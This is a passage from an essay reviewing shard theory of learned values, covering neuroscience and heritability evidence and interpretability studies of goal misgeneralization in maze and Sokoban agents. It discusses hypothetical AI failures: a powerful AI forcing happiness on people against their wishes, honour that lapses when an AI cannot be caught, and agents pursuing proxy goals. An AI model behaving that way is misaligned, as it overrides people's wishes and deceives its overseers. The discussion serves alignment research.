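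Byrnes thinks a very powerful AI with only the first desire might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He wants the AI to have the second kind as well, so that people who want to keep living normal lives can. But he worries that in the long run, desires about outcomes will suppress the others.

His earlier point about which desires resist change suggests how this could happen. A desire for people to be happy in the future counts against any plan that would weaken it, while pride in respecting their wishes may not. Suppose the AI revises its values 50 times to remove conflicts, and each revision has a 2 per cent chance of deleting a desire that doesn't protect itself. That desire would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving all 50 revisions. The resulting AI would be more coherent and would still want people to be happy, but it might no longer care what they want.

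Byrnes also asks whether a sense of honour would last in an AI so powerful that it never risked getting caught. He notes that the thought of being exposed helps discourage people from lying. He argues both sides in a dialogue with himself. The optimist points out that people can be motivated by how they would appear to a cartoon character, who can't catch anyone. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power over others do end up behaving badly, and suspects that pride in one's virtues needs occasional contact with someone who might disapprove.

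## How well does the account fit human values?

Byrnes's optimist and pessimist both argue from how people behave, and Pope and Turner first offered shard theory as an account of human values. It rests on three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random. Genes set its large-scale layout, but most of the fine wiring comes from learning.
2. The brain learns by prediction. It constantly guesses what it will sense or think next, and adjusts when it guesses wrong. Machine learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the data themselves supply the right answers.
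3. The brain learns by reinforcement, with inborn circuits supplying the reward.

### The evidence from neuroscience

Pope and Turner took much of this picture from Byrnes. Some of the best evidence for the first assumption comes from newborn ferrets. When neuroscientists rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes into the brain's hearing pathway, the auditory cortex developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex normally does. The function of a patch of cortex therefore seems to depend heavily on its input.

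Another argument, about storage capacity, comes up in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 critique of shard theory by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. One participant estimates that the adult cortex and cerebellum can store about 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome contains about 10⁹. With a millionth of the capacity, the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one. But another participant points out that a short program can generate far more data than it contains, so the genome could still specify a lot of inborn structure.

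Miller objects that imaging studies have found genetic influences on the structure of the whole cortex. Byrnes replies that the assumption is only about local wiring. He compares the cortex to an image-recognition network before training, whose designers have decided which layers connect and how nearby pixels relate, but whose weights are random. In the same way, genes may predispose a region to learn certain kinds of pattern without specifying the patterns. But even the local wiring is no longer random by the time a young mammal first sees. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and help organize the visual system.

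Some evidence for the second assumption comes from neurons in the visual cortex of mice that fire when the scene stops moving while the mouse is still running. These neurons apparently compare what the mouse sees with what it should see given its own movement. This is good evidence that the brain makes predictions, but weaker evidence that it builds most of its world model by correcting them.

The third assumption has the most direct support. In the 1990s, recordings from monkeys showed that neurons releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger, fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. If a light reliably comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, they fall briefly silent. Their activity resembles the error signal in actor-critic learning,

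δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, and V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, before (s) and after (s′) the step.

Neuroscientists have since found that dopamine does more than this. In 2025, researchers in London reported that in one part of the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions, dopamine in mice tracks how unexpected an action is, not how much reward it brings. So repeating an action in a particular context may be enough to strengthen it there. If the same is true of people, some of their habits don't come from reward, and Pope and Turner's definition of a shard would not cover those habits.

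The striatum may also do something like the bidding in shard theory. In the lamprey, a primitive fish, separate brain regions for behaviours such as tracking prey or fleeing send signals to the striatum, which allows only the behaviour with the strongest signal. If people worked the same way, the baby torn between the kitchen and the playroom would go to the kitchen. But the lamprey's behaviours look largely inborn, so they offer a model of how bids might combine without showing that learned shards make them.

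### Charity, obedience and temptation

Pope and Turner use shard theory to explain several oddities of human behaviour. One is that people who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child often give little to save children abroad. On their account, the rewards that taught people to be kind, such as a friend's smile, mostly came when the other person was nearby, so the resulting shards respond more strongly to someone in view.

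Pope and Turner give a similar explanation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments from the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to another person, who was really an actor and felt nothing. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. About a fifth went that far when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 30 per cent when the volunteers had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Pope and Turner suggest that parents and teachers reward obedience, and that this creates shards that respond to an authority figure in the room.

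Shard theory's proponents don't claim that they could have predicted how many volunteers would obey in Milgram's experiments. The theory does suggest that obedience should fall when the authority is further away or the victim is closer, as it did. But we would expect the same if people were born with a tendency to defer to leaders and with sympathy for anyone they can see suffering.

The theory better fits the behavior of shoppers who avoid the sweets aisle, which is the Oreo case again. A 1970 experiment supports the idea that seeing a treat matters in itself. Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen told young children that they could have a better snack if they waited. The snacks on offer were the same throughout, but the children waited about 11 minutes on average when both snacks were out of sight and only about 1 minute when both were in front of them.

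Many people would also take $500 now over $505 tomorrow, but would prefer $505 in a year and a day to $500 in a year. This rules out exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Someone who takes the $500 now must have a daily factor below 500/505, or about 0.99, and would then also prefer $500 in a year to $505 a day later. Pope and Turner propose that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards, but admit that they can't satisfactorily explain why.

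Hyperbolic discounting offers a simpler explanation, in which an amount A after t days is worth

V = A / (1 + kt)

With k at 0.02, 505 dollars tomorrow is worth 495 dollars today, so a person prefers 500 dollars today. When both payments are a year further away, the 500 dollars is worth 60.2 dollars today and the 505 dollars is worth 60.7, so the person prefers the 505. One formula with one adjustable number produces both choices, without any change in the person's values between contexts. Experimenters could test the two explanations by keeping the amounts and dates fixed and putting real banknotes on the table in one condition. The formula predicts the same choices with or without the notes, whereas a shard that responds to the sight of money should make people less patient when the notes are visible.

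Researchers knew about all these oddities before 2022, so the oddities could have shaped the theory. Shard theory could also have explained the opposite results. If most of Milgram's volunteers had refused to continue, we could have credited their compassion shards. To make a real prediction, we need to know the history of rewards first. For example, experimenters could reward children for sharing in only one room, then see whether they share less in rooms that are less like it. Shard theory predicts that they will, but so does the ordinary theory of conditioning. A more distinctive test would be whether the children then plan ahead so that they can share, for instance by saving some of their sweets to give away later.

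### The pigeons that finished what they started

The sunk-cost bias is a tendency to continue with something because one has already put effort into it, even when something better is available. Pigeons show this bias too, which Pope and Turner concede is awkward for shard theory. A theory of learned values would naturally trace the bias to upbringing, since adults praise children for finishing things and scold them for waste. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued along these lines in 1999 that adults apply a cultural rule against waste too widely, and that animals and young children should be free of the bias.

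Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe (2012), in *Sunk Cost*, trained pigeons to peck a green key 30 times or a red key 10 times for the same food. With no pecks invested, every bird chose red. In other trials, a bird first made some of the 30 pecks on green, then pecked a white key in the middle, and then chose between finishing on green and switching to red. Two groups of four birds produced nearly the same results:

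| Pecks already made on green | Pecks left on green | Pecks needed on red | Stayed with green, first group | Stayed with green, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 95.5% | 95.8% |

Red was never worse than green, yet the birds usually went back to green. With so few birds, the preference in the first row was not statistically significant in either group, but it was very clear in the second row, where staying took five extra pecks.

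Another four birds also made the initial pecks, but the number of pecks left on green was random for them. They strongly preferred red however many pecks they had already made. A simple reluctance to waste effort would have kept them on green too. The bias seems to depend on having learned that each peck on green brings food closer, which fits a theory of learned, context-dependent behaviour. In another experiment, pigeons showed the bias only if they had been fed during training for continuing with the more laborious option after putting work into it.

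But other pigeons, which had been rewarded for persisting in the past, gave up sooner than birds that hadn't. Uncertainty also affects persistence. Pattison and colleagues describe an experiment by Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino in which half the trials brought a reward after 10 pecks and the rest took at least 40. Pigeons generally started a new trial after 10 unrewarded pecks if a signal showed how many they had made, and generally kept pecking without that information.

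Effort may also change how much an animal values what follows. Pattison and colleagues cite a study in which starlings learned two colours, one after flying 16 metres and the other after flying 4. Both colours led to identical food, but most of the birds preferred the first even when they could choose without flying. If an inborn feature of reinforcement makes rewards count for more after hard work, shard theory could explain the pigeons' bias without a social lesson about waste. But that would be another explanation after the fact, and genes would account for the direction of the bias.

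The pigeons also show how long a small inefficiency can persist under reinforcement. They had at least 30 training sessions. They got food whichever key they chose, so staying with green took only a little extra time and effort.

### Habits and plans

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether an action is a habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever and gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets by letting them eat some and injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other rats got the same injections at times unrelated to eating. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered pellets. If it had, even a rat that pressed purely out of habit could have learned to stop because the pellets were now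 unpleasant.

A rat that presses the lever because it wants a pellet should press less after the injections. If seeing the lever triggers the press, the rat should keep pressing, because the injections did not weaken that connection. When Adams compared different amounts of training, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than rats that still liked pellets, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much.

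We can describe the two kinds of rat with two ways of valuing a press. A planner works out

planned value = Σ P(outcome | press) × current value of the outcome

and this drops as soon as the pellets become disgusting. A cached value is a number left over from training, and changes only after more presses. Suppose a pellet was worth 1 and is now worth 0. A rat that gives 80 per cent of the weight to planning values a press at 0.2, while one that gives planning only 20 per cent still values it at 0.8.

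Heavily trained rats are therefore good evidence for cached behaviour, while lightly trained rats are evidence for a different process. Damage to different parts of the striatum separates the two processes. Rats with damage to the outer part stay sensitive to the pellets' value even after long training, while rats with damage to part of the inner region act from habit after short training. Shard theory allows for planning, and a pellet shard that judged plans by whether they led to tasty pellets would pass the test. But this requires a planner that can use newly changed values, and Chan and Lang both found the theory vague about its planner.

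People's habits can depend strongly on context. In 2011, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers popcorn that was fresh or a week old. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn. This is close to what shard theory would predict. Habits are harder to produce in the laboratory, however. In 2009, researchers reported that people who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, unlike those who had trained for one day. Another team later tried five times to create habits through longer training and failed each time.

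Other evidence for two systems in people comes from a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011. A person chooses one of two symbols. Each leads to its own pair of further options 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise to the other symbol's pair. Suppose someone picks the first symbol, lands on the second symbol's pair, and wins money there. A habit learner would pick the first symbol again, because a win followed it. A planner would switch to the second symbol, which leads to that pair more often. People's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

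### Are values inherited?

Miller's main objection is that shard theory makes the mind too much of a blank slate, because many human values are heritable. The heritability of a trait is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences:

h² = genetic variance / total variance

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest method, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' political views correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, heritability is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 40 per cent. By the same method, the home the twins shared accounts for 5 per cent of the variance, and everything that makes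 twins from one home differ, including measurement error, accounts for the other 55 per cent.

Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49 per cent. He puts the heritability of political values and the main dimensions of personality at about 40 per cent, and lists studies finding that moral intuitions, religiosity and tastes in food are also heritable. He also argues that the influence of genes should fade with age if they only set up a few rewards before birth and learning did the rest. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

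High heritability doesn't mean that a trait is inborn, and an inborn trait can have low heritability. Genes give people two arms, for example, but most of the variation in number of arms comes from accidents, so its heritability is close to zero. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*, go further, calling heritability a correlative value and denying that it measures either the relative contributions of nature and nurture or the variance that genes explain. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* also argued that the statistic can't support Miller's conclusion. When Miller asked what measure would be better, the commenter had none to offer, but said he still thought human values were largely genetic.

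Pope and Turner were surprised by the comparison to a blank slate. They roughly guessed that genes account for about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. They say their theory is mainly about how genes influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Genes could affect which experiences a person finds rewarding, how fast different parts of the brain learn, or which surroundings a person seeks out.

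Byrnes offers this explanation for why heritability might rise with age. A girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing won't hold them if she has never heard of them. By adulthood, she will probably have come across the arguments and found them appealing.

A small model shows how learned values can become more heritable. Suppose that nobody is born with political views and that genes affect only how rewarding people find order. Each year, this moves a person's views by 0.1 × g, where g varies between people with a variance of 1. Chance experiences add a random shift with a variance of 0.1. After t years, the genetic part of the variance is (0.1t)² and the chance part is 0.1t, so

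h² = 0.01t² / (0.01t² + 0.1t) = t / (t + 10)

In the model, heritability rises from 33 per cent at age 5 to 50 per cent at 10 and 80 per cent at 40, although people learn every view they hold. It rises because a steady push in one direction accumulates, while chance shifts partly cancel out. This answers Miller's argument from age, but an inborn value that matured late could produce the same figures.

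His point about families is harder to answer. He reports that shared family environment usually explains little of the difference between people's values. Parents control many of their children's rewards, so if a trainer could reliably shape values through rewards, which is Chan's seventh thesis, children from the same home should resemble each other more. Byrnes notes that parents can't directly access a child's reward circuits or see the child's thoughts, as an AI developer might be able to do with an AI. Twin studies also usually compare families within a single culture, so they can't show how growing up in a different culture would have changed the children's values. Given these two points, rewards may still shape values, but ordinary parenting provides little support for the claim that someone who controls some of the rewards can choose which values result.

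### Can genes target a concept?

Miller and the shard theorists also disagree about what genes could build. Pope and Turner argue that the genome can't connect a fear response directly to the concept of death, because that concept is learned and will involve different neurons in different people. Miller answers that natural selection keeps whatever genetic variants lead to useful behaviour, however obscure the path of development, so genes never have to locate anything in a finished brain. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them.

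Turner accepts that evolution has made people likely to behave usefully in dangerous situations. He denies only that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death. Another participant in the discussion of Miller's essay compares the fear of death with blinking. Babies can blink at birth, so genes may well specify that circuit directly, but fear of death in the abstract appears later and seems to need a lot of experience. The spider's eyes are like blinking in this respect, because genes can build an eye without any information about what the spider will learn.

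So genes must shape abstract values indirectly, but their influence could still be quite specific. Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Turner that the inborn reward circuitry is crude. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. He also thinks that inborn rewards change with development, for instance when sex drive increases at puberty, which would account for some values that appear late. Such a system could reward attention from friends or status among rivals, while each person learns who their friends and rivals are.

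Such a system would make the account of human values more plausible by bringing it closer to Miller's. It would also make the explanations of obedience and of charity toward people nearby harder to test, since the rewards behind them might come from inborn social drives as well as from smiles and school. Researchers would have to compare people with similar genes but different histories of reward to separate these sources.

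### Deliberation and culture

*Shard Theory*, a 2024 essay by a new cognitive science graduate, compares Chan's nine theses with cognitive psychology. It accepts that conditioning depends on context but argues that the theory neglects top-down control. Attention can be bottom-up, as when a bright colour or something once rewarding catches the eye, or top-down, as when someone makes herself concentrate on a lecture. Conscious thought can connect experiences from different contexts and make a person's values more coherent. For example, a dieter reaching for juice may remember the diet and take water instead.

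The author also doubts that the reward system can determine what people become conscious of, which shards would have to do if they bid by bringing memories to mind. But one experiment in the essay suggests a partial answer. People searched displays for circles of a certain colour, and some colours earned them money. They became faster at finding the colours that had earned them money, and the effect was stronger in those who released more dopamine. Past rewards therefore affect what gets people's attention, though this doesn't show that they determine which memories come to mind.

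On AXRP, Pope suggested that abstract reflection and food preferences mostly involve different shards, and that few people choose an apple by asking what sort of person they want to be. Filan objected that he is a vegan and turns down meat on menus because of his principles, although he doesn't think it tastes bad. Pope replied that this is unusual but possible. He suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend moral concern to animals as unlike themselves as fish.

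If people do learn such a preference, it is a shard that makes other shards more coherent. But Pope did not explain which rewards would create it, or why it changes some people's diets but not most people's. According to the essay on *Shard Theory*, if far-sighted plans reliably beat cravings, as Chan's fifth thesis might suggest, nobody would need to go on a diet, and addiction would be rare.

Culture poses a different problem. People imitate others from infancy, and according to the essay, most of the concepts behind their long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. Someone may refuse pork all her life without ever receiving a particular reward for refusing it. Shard theorists can say that she learned the rule through predictive learning, and that reinforcement taught her to follow the customs of people she cares about. The content of the value would then come from her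 community, so knowing her rewards would not be enough to predict what she refuses to eat.

The essay also challenges the claim that a learner's architecture matters little, observing that a dog raised as a human would not end up with human values. This comparison shows that experience alone doesn't determine values, but it doesn't show which difference between dogs and people matters, because they differ in their inborn rewards as well as in their capacity for language and planning.

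### Why people mostly leave the reward button alone

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats will press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. In later experiments, rats pressed until they were exhausted and ignored food even when starving. These animals came close to wireheading, but a rat starts pressing by accident and doesn't need any idea of reward. This fits Turner's warning about early contact with the button.

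People can foresee the effects of a drug or an electrode before trying it, and most decline. Pope argues that the brain's internal scores shape people's thoughts but aren't what people want. Hardly anyone would choose brain surgery that left them falsely convinced that all was well. Such reluctance is the best human evidence for Turner's argument, because it shows that a learner can understand reward, know how to get more of it, and still prefer other things.

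People can predict reward without making it their goal, but this doesn't show how common such learners would be under stronger pressure, since the human reward system leaves people so much room not to pursue reward. The system also discourages excess. A first glass of juice may taste wonderful and a third disgusting, whereas many drugs bypass this and cause addiction. People also have ordinary reasons to avoid heroin, such as illness and arrest, so refusing it is only weak evidence that they are protecting their values. One commenter on *Shard Theory* thinks people's ability to predict reward supports the opposite conclusion, and that advanced systems with equally good predictions will probably work out what reward is and make it their goal, though human behaviour shows that the second step doesn't have to follow from the first.

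Philosophers have tried to remove the practical objections by imagining a machine that gives a lifetime of perfectly convincing pleasant experiences. Many people say they wouldn't plug in. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people to suppose they were already in such a machine and could leave, about half said they would stay. Their answers may depend more on attachment to the life they already have than on a settled view of pleasure and reality.

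## Can shards be found inside trained networks?

We can learn only a limited amount about what people value from questions about imaginary machines. Researchers can study an artificial network more directly by recording its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), changing some of them, and running the same situation again. But to find shards this way, they need to know what a shard would look like.

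### Is there anything to look for?

Ngo complains that shard theory isn't a theory, or even a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already believe, that neural networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He would rather ask how simple rules combine into larger units that pursue goals, and how those units might form something like a rational agent. He thinks shard theorists ignore this question because they are so determined to refute the view of agents as utility maximizers. Another critic says the theory starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate with each other, but leaves out the steps in between.

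Turner answered that the phrase "a set of heuristics" suggests many shallow statistical rules, whereas he is interested in how rules interlock and gradually build up intelligence. He agreed that there is a substantial gap in the middle. He had stopped writing about the theory partly because he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards tied to different situations, and he decided to look for evidence instead.

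Chan pointed out in 2022 that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. He called for a formal model, even a toy one, and suggested looking for shards in small reinforcement-learning agents. Another critic asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in some contexts, or something else. Turner accepted that the theory needs more precision, but noted that people can check a prediction even if the reasoning behind it was informal.

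Pope and Turner's definition covers too much to provide a test. Millidge's version, in which training builds loosely coupled circuits that each promote a behaviour, is easier to refute. Suppose a mouse in a maze can go either to some cheese or to a corner. Millidge's hypothesis and his two alternatives then lead us to expect different things:

| Hypothesis | If we disable whatever leads the mouse to the cheese | Where cheese and corner compete |
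|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled circuits | It goes to the corner as skilfully as before | Near the output, as rival actions |
| Competing interpretations | It behaves as if there were no cheese | Earlier, as rival readings of the maze |
| One tightly coupled circuit | It gets worse at mazes in general | Nowhere in particular |

A mouse that sees no cheese will also go to the corner, so behaviour alone can hardly distinguish loosely coupled circuits from competing interpretations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find where in the network the competition happens.

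When Millidge wrote, he knew of almost no studies of reasonably large networks trained with policy gradients, and the evidence from other kinds of network was mixed. In Inception V1, an image classifier, each high-level feature depends on many lower-level ones, which looks more like one big circuit than several separate ones. In language models, researchers had isolated separate circuits for particular jobs, such as identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object.

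### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known attempt to fill this gap began with experiments on goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left and the coin is always at the far right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that agents trained on it learn to run to the end of the level and don't reliably collect the coin. Similarly, agents trained in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner ignored the cheese and went to that corner when the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else.

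More varied training helps, but the amount of variety needed depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. In the mazes, agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

An agent that runs past the coin has learned something other than what the trainers intended, but it may still have just one goal. Turner argues that the maze agents must have learned more than one goal when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5×5 corner region, because going to the region earns no reward unless the mouse then finds the cheese. However, a single routine of going to the region and then looking for cheese would also earn the reward. Experimenters can test for this routine, because a mouse that had it would never turn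 aside for cheese elsewhere.

Langosco's agents also seemed to prefer colour to shape when a new maze forced them to choose between an object with the training goal's colour and one with its shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examines this preference in more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze. The agents learned to detect the goal through a single, arbitrary colour channel of the image. Changing the random seed alone could change an agent's preference after retraining, so it is risky to draw general conclusions from one trained network. This also casts some doubt on Chan's seventh thesis, that trainers can reliably shape values through rewards, at least when the rewards don't distinguish between the candidate values.

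### Cheese or corner?

Under Turner's supervision, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco's maze networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It takes in a picture of the maze and produces probabilities for moving in each of four directions or standing still. Langosco's team had trained it with PPO for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, giving a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right 5×5 region.

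Turner had predicted that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the corner. To test this, Mini and colleagues placed cheese anywhere in the maze. They looked at 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. If it had always ignored cheese outside the corner region, or always gone for it, the network would have been poor evidence for shards.

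The researchers then tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner. The other two were the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Their formula was right 82.4 per cent of the time, with about 38 per cent fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". So the choice depends partly on the context. Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it, but stayed near 82 per cent when the researchers left out either of the other two.

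Sensitivity to distance doesn't require several shards, because one fixed set of values can produce different choices at different distances. Suppose a mouse values cheese and the corner equally, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.95. Cheese 10 steps away is then worth 0.60 and a corner 20 steps away is worth 0.36, so the mouse goes for the cheese. If the cheese is instead 30 steps away, it is worth only 0.21, so the mouse goes to the corner.

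But this mouse would care about steps, not straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after accounting for steps. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, as we would expect of a shard. But the evidence is fairly weak. Leaving out straight-line distance reduced the accuracy of the predictions by less than one percentage point. Across 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, its effect was zero in three and the opposite of what they expected in one. The researchers are also more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps.

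A forum version of the study, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a mouse that came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner. The researchers interpret this as a conflict between a cheese shard and a corner shard. The mouse's behavior is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for nearby cheese, but the researchers chose this maze because it was interesting, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

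### Moving the cheese inside the network

Convolutional layers arrange their activations in grids called channels, where each position corresponds roughly to a position in the image. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations each. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high activations wherever the cheese was.

To check whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

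A stricter measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swaps from mazes with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities by 1.26 per cent, and swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88 per cent. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second kind of swap should have left the probabilities almost unchanged. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels instead changed them by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent.

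Mini and colleagues also showed that they could steer the mouse by setting a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to a large positive value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability of taking the correct i-th step on the shortest path to the target. In 13×13 mazes the average was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures sound high, but at 0.647 per step the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is only 1.3 per cent. At 0.695 it is 2.6 per cent. (A mouse that makes a wrong move can still turn back.) Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking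 cheese that the researchers didn't find. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were also harder to steer towards.

Another method was to record the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then take the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. The researchers computed a similar "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to that corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, which surprised the researchers.

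The last result counts against a single tightly coupled circuit, in which we would expect the two changes to interfere with each other or spoil the mouse's navigation. It is less clear that the cheese vector measures how much the mouse wants cheese. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Mini and colleagues think subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from seeing cheese at that location. A utility maximizer would also stop walking towards cheese it couldn't see, so this experiment fits competing interpretations at least as well as it fits separate circuits for each behaviour.

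Evidence from the layers near the output adds to this doubt. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a student project on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer have a clear meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". These channels point towards the cheese when it is in the top right region, but often point to the corner when it is elsewhere. One explanation is that many separate components each push for an action and the final layers add these up, as in Lang's formula for bids. But if a single channel can point to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, the two goals share some machinery at this stage. Nobody has traced a complete circuit from detecting the cheese to choosing a move that leads to it.

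The maze study therefore supports the weaker parts of shard theory. Reinforcement gave a network two goals, and which one it pursued depended on the situation. The study doesn't establish that each goal has its own circuit.

### Would a better learner just go for the cheese?

One critic thought the result was due to the learner's limitations. He predicted that DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy partly on imagined experience, would reach the cheese much more often after training in the same mazes. He offered to bet at even odds that it would succeed in more than 90 per cent of the test mazes, and gave it about a one in five chance of succeeding in more than 99 per cent. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by 90 per cent and very surprised by 99.

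Turner doesn't think the original network was too weak. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Another network had trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region, as big as many of the mazes, and still sometimes went to the corner.

Nobody seems to have published the Dreamer test. It would be worth running, but a high score would be hard to interpret. Cheese in the training mazes is always near the corner, so a learned model of the environment could predict reward from either the cheese or the corner. If Dreamer chose the cheese anyway, the reason might be its learning biases rather than stronger optimization. In the mouse mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, pursuit of the proxy usually disappeared only when enough of the training mazes distinguished the proxy from the goal.

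Dreamer also doesn't search through possible moves when it acts, as the critic acknowledged. A more informative test would compare the maze network with an agent that does search, and train both with the cheese in a few fixed squares scattered around the maze. Turner expects that this training would bring even the original network closer to pursuing cheese everywhere.

### Learning to plan without a planner

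Turner also thought that search would be very awkward for a deep convolutional network to represent. Research on Sokoban suggests that some networks can learn something close to search. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

The agent in these studies comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It has no built-in planner or model of the game, and learns by ordinary reinforcement. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. If experimenters make it wait a few steps at the start, it solves more levels, as a planner might. But extra time could also help an agent that had learned complicated rules of thumb instead of planning.

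Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside such an agent for plans. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and acted on them. To find the plans, they used probes, simple formulas that try to read information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one of their probes predicts whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction. It gives each possible answer *k* (up, down, left, right or never) the score

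sₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 activations at that square, and wₖ is a list of weights fitted to examples of the agent's later behaviour. The highest score is the prediction. Probes that used the activations did far better than similar probes that used only the picture of the board. This matters because a powerful enough probe could work out the plan by itself.

The predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed after running into an obstacle. While the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plan became more accurate.

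They then changed the plans. Adding wₖ to the activations at a square makes the network represent answer *k* there more strongly. In levels with a short and a long route, they marked squares on the short route as "never" and marked the start of the long route with the direction to take. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent with random vectors of similar size. It pushed a box the long way round in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent with random vectors. In the first layer, the effect on boxes was much weaker, at 56.2 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent.

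These were simple levels that the researchers designed themselves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended in about half of cases. If the researchers imposed a bad plan and then stopped interfering, the agent usually made a better one and followed it.

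The agent had also learned to walk in circles at the start of a level, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it was circling. Circling seems to give it time to plan before it makes a move it can't undo, whereas an agent using stored responses would not need that time.

### A search built from small rules

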